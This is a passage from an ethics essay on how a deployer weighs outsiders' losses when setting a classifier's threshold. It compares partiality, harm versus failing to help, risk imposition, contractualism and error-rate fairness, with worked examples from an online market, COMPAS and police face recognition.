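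The argument for giving outsiders' losses a weight below 1 is that a deployer has special duties to the people it serves, and that these duties permit it to give those people's interests more weight than other people's. If so, it may choose a threshold that favours them.

### Whom a deployer owes more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts natural duties, which we have to everyone, with special obligations, which we have only to some people, such as friends, fellow citizens and anyone to whom we have made a promise. Most deployers have some special obligations. For example, a bank has made promises to its customers, and taxpayers fund a police force to protect them. How far these obligations extend depends on where they come from.

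The political philosopher David Miller defends special duties to compatriots. According to *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, he sees nationality as a commitment to a group of people who are expected to return it. A Swede who rescues another Swede from the water before a foreigner would expect the same in return. Miller accepts that nobody chooses where they are born, but denies that this makes nationality irrelevant. Nobody chooses their eye colour either, yet it matters when a film needs an actor to play a blue-eyed character.

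In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan thinks shared culture and values are too weak a basis for favouring compatriots, because some compatriots lack them and many foreigners have them. He believes people owe their compatriots something because they cooperate with each other, and owe the nation itself gratitude for its language, institutions and much else. By that reasoning, a foreign nurse who has worked in Britain for twenty years may have a stronger claim on the British police than a citizen who left as a baby.

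Goodin (1988) argues in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that special duties are general duties that a community has divided among its members. Everyone on a crowded beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but they would get in one another's way if they all jumped in, so they appoint a lifeguard. States look after their own citizens for much the same reason. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) applies this idea to companies. On that view, a bank concentrates on its customers because the arrangement generally works well, and strangers' losses matter just as much as customers' losses.

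### How much extra weight those duties justify

Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) contains the best-known argument for impartiality. Singer argues that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle makes no exception for distance or nationality, so a starving stranger in Bengal has as strong a claim as the child in the pond. Applied to a classifier, it implies giving outsiders' losses a weight of 1, the same as insiders' losses.

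Impartiality still allows special duties as a practical arrangement. Goodin points out that hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than with a small share of every doctor's time. But this arrangement does not permit a doctor to take blood from a colleague's patient to treat her own.

In reply to critics who start from equal concern, Miller argues that one person's suffering can matter as much as another's without giving everyone an equally strong reason to relieve it. He imagines Ismail, who is seriously malnourished in a refugee camp in Mogadishu. Before deciding how strong his own reason to donate is, Miller would want to know who is responsible for Ismail's condition, whether others will help and whether any of them have a special duty to do so.

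These questions strengthen the claim of someone a classifier has wrongly flagged. The deployer caused the loss, so by Miller's own test it has a stronger reason than a bystander to prevent or repair that loss. His account makes the second step of the argument plausible when a deployer chooses whom to help, but it doesn't show that the same loyalty applies when the deployer itself causes the harm.

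### Helping and harming

McMahan thinks the amount of partiality that is permissible depends on whether someone is handing out benefits, preventing harm or causing harm. People may be most partial when handing out benefits. For example, a parent may buy an expensive present for their own child even if the money would do more good for poorer children. People may be less partial when preventing harm, although most people think a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers. They may be least partial when causing harm. A parent may not kill an innocent child to save two of their own who need organ transplants. McMahan adds that the limits on favouring compatriots are probably stricter than those on favouring family, because nationality is a weaker basis for partiality.

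A false positive usually belongs in the last group, because it harms one person to protect another. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, defends national loyalty but makes much the same distinction. He argues that a state may favour its own members when it provides resources, but may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even for a large benefit to its citizens. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, also argues that priority for compatriots is limited in scope.

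Goodin goes further and finds that states must often be more careful with foreigners than with their own people. Under the international law he describes, a government may requisition a citizen's ship for public use if it pays compensation, but it may not normally take a foreigner's. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property, but not property across the border. American law at the time capped a nuclear operator's liability at $560 million, but Goodin says the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover if a reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada.

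One explanation is that citizens share the benefits of roads, armies and power stations, so they can fairly bear some of the burdens, while foreigners get little in return. Members of an organisation that deploys a filter likewise gain from its protection and can fairly put up with some of its mistakes, so the deployer might need a stricter threshold for outsiders than for members. Britain's limits on industrial risk similarly protect a plant's neighbours more than its workers. Goodin's legal examples are weaker evidence about morality, because many of these rules may exist to protect governments from one another.

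The transplant comparison also makes most false positives look worse than they are. The parent in that case uses the child's death to save the others. When a filter bars honest people, the harm to them is a side effect and doesn't help stop dishonest people. Many philosophers judge harm caused as a side effect less severely than harm used as a means, so some partiality may still be permissible here. But they still distinguish causing harm as a side effect from failing to help.

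Some false positives withhold a benefit rather than do harm in this sense, as when a charity wrongly rejects an applicant as a fraud. On McMahan's account, the charity then has much more room to favour its own members. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in software that gives out grants but unacceptable in software that freezes accounts.

### When inaction also harms outsiders

The distinction between harming people and failing to help them is a poor guide when both errors hurt the same outsiders. A platform that gives less weight to harm it fails to prevent than to harm it causes will leave up too many threats against people abroad, because it is reluctant to hide those same people's harmless comments. They would want the threshold that minimises their total losses from both errors.

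If both errors affect the same outsiders, the deployer should probably weigh them as a doctor would, by what they do to the people concerned. Baron's experiments suggest that people judge harming foreigners much more severely than failing to help them, but they don't show that foreigners want others to make decisions for them on that basis. The distinction between harming and failing to help matters more if the two errors affect different outsiders, because someone whose comment is wrongly removed may get nothing from the protection.

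A deployer that fails to act on a threat may also be more responsible for the harm than a passer-by who ignores one, since the passer-by has only failed to help. A platform that recommends the threatening post to thousands of people has contributed to the harm, so it cannot defend a strict threshold by saying that it did nothing.

### When a state acts for its citizens

Officials can argue that they are trustees of the public's safety. A private person may choose to take on more risk for the sake of others, but a minister who accepts a higher risk of terrorism to spare foreigners from wrongful stops imposes that risk on the public.

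This is a good reason for officials to take citizens' safety seriously, but citizens can't authorise a government to do what they may not do themselves. If a parent may not kill a stranger's child to save two of their own, they may not hire someone else to do it. Many philosophers accept that a state may do some harm to innocent people to avert a very large danger to its citizens. The threshold may then fall because a missed case would do more harm, even if foreigners' losses still count in full.

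Goodin limits the trustee argument differently. He compares states to lawyers, who may press a client's case as hard as possible only if the other side also has a lawyer. A state may likewise concentrate on its own citizens only if everyone else has a state able to protect them. People without one, such as refugees, are the responsibility of all states together, so it would be wrong for any state to press its citizens' claims strongly at their expense. Goodin thinks the present way of assigning people to states works so badly that giving priority to compatriots is often wrong, "perhaps ordinarily". Miller partly agrees. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, he says that protecting basic rights cannot be left to each state alone.

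Many people whom classifiers flag have no effective protector. In *Valuing Immigrant Lives*, Ramji-Nogales doubts that Honduras could influence American policy even if it knew what value the United States put on Hondurans' lives. She also warns that making a foreigner's value depend on reciprocity may reinforce existing power. On Goodin's account, a state has more reason to take care when a foreigner's own government is weak, although in a negotiation that weakness usually gives it less reason.

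Ramji-Nogales suggests measuring responsibility on a sliding scale. A civilian killed by American forces would count most, and someone harmed through a longer chain of causes would count less, but more than zero. Applied to classifiers, this scale would give more weight to a person a state's own soldiers attack by mistake than to one who loses a job abroad because a foreign employer misread that state's data.

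### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Whoever sets a threshold imposes a small risk on many people, a few of whom are harmed, but does not intend to harm any particular innocent person. Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity, as the threshold formula does. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, doubts that this measure captures everything that matters.

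An invented case shows what the alternatives add. An online market belongs to its 1,000 members, and 10,000 honest strangers also sell goods there each year. A filter bars sellers it suspects of fraud and freezes their accounts:

| Result in a year | People affected | Loss or saving each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | 100 members | $500 saved | $50,000 |
| Honest strangers wrongly barred | 10 | $2,000 lost | $20,000 |

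On average, the filter saves the members $50 each and costs the honest strangers $2 each. It passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if strangers' losses count in full. But the strangers bear all the losses and get none of the savings.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as boundaries that others may not cross without consent. Such a theory has trouble with risk, because it is hard to say how probable a crossing must be before the risk itself violates a right. If any chance were enough, nobody could drive a car. Nozick considers forbidding a risky act, allowing it if the person who acts compensates anyone it harms, and allowing it if that person compensates everyone it puts at risk.

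Compensating the ten honest strangers who were barred would cost each member $20 and still leave the members $30 better off. But the market has barred 110 sellers and doesn't know which ten are honest. Paying $2,000 to all of them would cost $220,000, far more than the filter saves. Paying every seller $2 in advance would cost little more than the $20,000 needed to compensate the ten, and the market wouldn't have to find its own mistakes. However, an honest seller who was then barred would still lose $1,998, unless they had used the $2 to buy insurance.

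Nozick doesn't think compensation makes every such act permissible. People fear some harms even when they know they will be compensated, which is a reason to forbid a system that might get them shot or jailed. Full compensation also lets whoever imposes the risk keep all the gain. In the example, the members keep $30,000, although the strangers might have bargained for a share if anyone had asked them first.

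His theory protects only people who had a right to what they lost. An owner may normally refuse to trade with anyone, so a market that turned strangers away without freezing their money would probably owe them nothing. The theory therefore protects people strongly against arrest and seizure, but very little against exclusion from a private service, even if it ruins them.

Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. He considers imposing a risk acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly all of them gain from being allowed to drive.

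The market's filter meets this condition only if the strangers gain from it too. For example, buyers might trust a market with less fraud, so that each honest stranger earns an extra $5 a year, which would more than make up for an expected loss of $2. If all the extra trade goes to members, the strangers bear the risk and gain nothing, so the filter is unacceptable however much it saves. The system must also be fair, so an average gain of $5 would not be enough if sellers from one country bore all the risk.

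The strangers' choice to sell in this market amounts to consent only if they knew about the filter and had a reasonable alternative. If they preferred this market to a similar one without a filter, that is good evidence that they thought the risk worthwhile. Someone whose custody photograph is in a police database made no such choice. The members' vote for the filter shows that they consent to the errors it makes about them, but they cannot consent for strangers.

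### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. They compare individual complaints, and usually deny that small gains to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. When a policy involves risk, they must decide whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, or their losses afterwards.

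*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the first approach, ex ante contractualism. On this view, each stranger can complain about an expected loss of $2 with the filter, while each member could complain about an expected loss of $50 without it. The member's complaint is stronger, so the filter is justifiable to everyone.

The second approach, ex post contractualism, compares what people eventually lose. A wrongly barred stranger loses $2,000, while no member would lose more than $500 to fraud. The stranger therefore has the stronger complaint, whether the filter protects a hundred members or a million. A common objection is that this test would forbid almost any useful activity that occasionally kills someone, such as flying aeroplanes over houses.

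The first approach has problems too. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this approach can't explain why victims should receive reasonable compensation. If the filter was justifiable to all 10,000 strangers beforehand, the ten who lose $2,000 seem to have no complaint left, although most people would think the market owes them something.

Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the first approach gives moral importance to irrelevant information about who the victims are. In the market, for example, each honest stranger faces a risk worth $2 before anyone applies. Once the filter has scored a particular seller at 0.90, that seller has a 10% chance of being honest and so an expected loss of $200, leaving aside anything a fraudster would lose. Barring the seller saves each member an expected 45 cents. The policy was easy to justify to unknown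 strangers but now looks very hard to justify to this seller, even though the filter has not changed.

Frick partly answers such cases by requiring that each stage of a policy be justifiable at the time if someone still controls it. But the market controls each decision to bar a seller, so the filter may fail that test. If so, the first approach would permit far fewer filters than it appeared to.

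In a related example, Hansson imagines two chemicals. One gives 5 in every 1,000 people a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, and the other raises the number with leukaemia from 10 to 15 in every 1,000. Each causes five cancers, but only the first chemical's victims can be identified. Societies usually spend more to save people they can identify, which Hansson finds hard to defend because the suffering is the same. People wrongly barred by a filter are usually like the leukaemia patients, since nobody can tell them apart from those correctly barred.

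Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This fits the market case better than counting either alone, because it explains why the ten can still complain and why the other 9,990 have less to complain about. But it leaves open how much weight each complaint should get, which a deployer would need to know to calculate a threshold.

### Whether error rates must be equal across groups

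How much outsiders' losses count is a separate question from how those losses should be distributed among them. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that fairness does not require a system to have the same false positive rate for every group, though equal rates are a popular proposal.

Long imagines a teacher grading two classes. In each class, 80% of the papers given a B deserved it, and the other 20% deserved an A.

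| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given wrongly | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers wrongly given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, an A student in class 2 who got a B, complains that his chance of being graded wrongly was four times that of an A student in class 1. Long thinks the teacher made a mistake but was not unfair to class 2. The teacher used the same standard for both classes, and the error rates differ because class 2 has more B papers.

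The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not rearrested, it had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. But 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested overall, and a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. To equalise the false positive rates, judges would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same estimated risk. If the score instead decided who received cash help, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants.

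Long would instead choose thresholds according to how much each error harms the people concerned. If detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, their threshold should be higher because of that extra harm, not because of the unequal rate. He also requires calibrated scores, because if the same score means a lower risk in one group, a single threshold treats that group's losses as less serious.

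Long's argument therefore gives little support to the British police face searches. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false candidate 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman. Different rates of offending cannot explain that gap, because none of those searches should have returned anyone. Suppose half the people police search for are in the database, and the software finds 99% of them in both groups. About 9% of the searches for Black women that return a candidate would then be false, compared with 0.1% for white women. A candidate returned at the same threshold would be much more likely to be wrong for a Black woman, which is unfair by Long's own standard.

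Even with calibrated scores, a critic can reply that errors compound when they keep falling on the same group. Someone who faces twelve checks a year, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 11% chance of at least one. At 10% per check, the chance is 72%. These figures assume the errors are independent. If the software keeps confusing the same few people with somebody else, the false alarms fall repeatedly on a smaller number of people. A fifth wrongful stop may be much worse than the first, because by then the person may have lost a job or stopped going to certain places.

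Long can accept most of this. He notes that harms may compound and that long-run effects must count. If repeated errors double the harm of a wrongful flag to one group, the cost ratio for that group rises from 4 to 8 and its threshold from 0.80 to 0.89. The group's false positive rate will fall, but it may still differ from other groups' rates.

The reply still shows that a deployer can't ignore false positive rates. The harm from another error depends on how many errors the group has already suffered, so the deployer needs the rate to estimate that harm. Errors can also corrupt the data used to check calibration. A wrongful arrest creates a record, which the next system may treat as evidence that the person is dangerous. Long acknowledges that COMPAS measures rearrest, not reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, scores can match the arrest figures perfectly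 and still overstate that group's risk of reoffending.

### What each view requires of a threshold

In the online market, wrongly barring a seller does four times as much harm as missing a fraud. The table shows the lowest probability of fraud at which the market may bar a seller under each view, assuming that the scores are calibrated and that the members of each group face similar risks.

| View | Threshold | Condition |
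|---|---|---|
| Singer's impartiality | 0.80 | Strangers' losses count in full |
| Loyalty to members, with strangers at half weight | 0.67 | Loyalty covers harm as well as help |
| Miller's and McMahan's limits on partiality | 0.80 or higher | Freezing an account counts as harming its owner |
| Nozick, with compensation | 0.80 | Members pay for all the strangers' losses |
| Hansson's fair exchange | No single figure | Every stranger gains more than the risk costs them |
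| Frick's prospects beforehand | 0.29 | The market judges the policy before it scores anyone |
| Losses afterwards | Only certainty | A barred stranger loses more than any member would |

Frick's approach gives such a low figure because it compares individuals' expected losses instead of group totals. Barring one more honest stranger costs each of the 10,000 strangers an expected 20 cents, while stopping one more fraudster saves each of the 1,000 members 50 cents. The cost ratio is therefore 0.4, the same as if the market compared totals but gave strangers' losses a tenth of the weight of members' losses. If all the wrongful bars fell on 100 sellers identifiable in advance, each further error would cost each of them $20, and the threshold would rise to 0.98.

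The result of the approach based on losses afterwards can change just as sharply. If a quick appeal cut a barred stranger's loss from $2,000 to $200, a member defrauded of $500 would have the stronger complaint. Strictly applied, the approach would then let the market bar any number of strangers to save one member that $500.

Under Hansson's condition, the limit on errors depends on what the strangers get in return. If the filter earns each of them $5 a year, it can wrongly bar fewer than 25 of the 10,000, because at 25 their expected loss would equal their gain. The market would have to set a threshold that keeps errors below that number, and check that no group of strangers bears more than its share.

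Equalising false positive rates across groups of sellers would usually require a separate threshold for each group. Long would keep one threshold for all of them unless wrongly barring a seller, or missing a fraud, did more harm in one group than in another.
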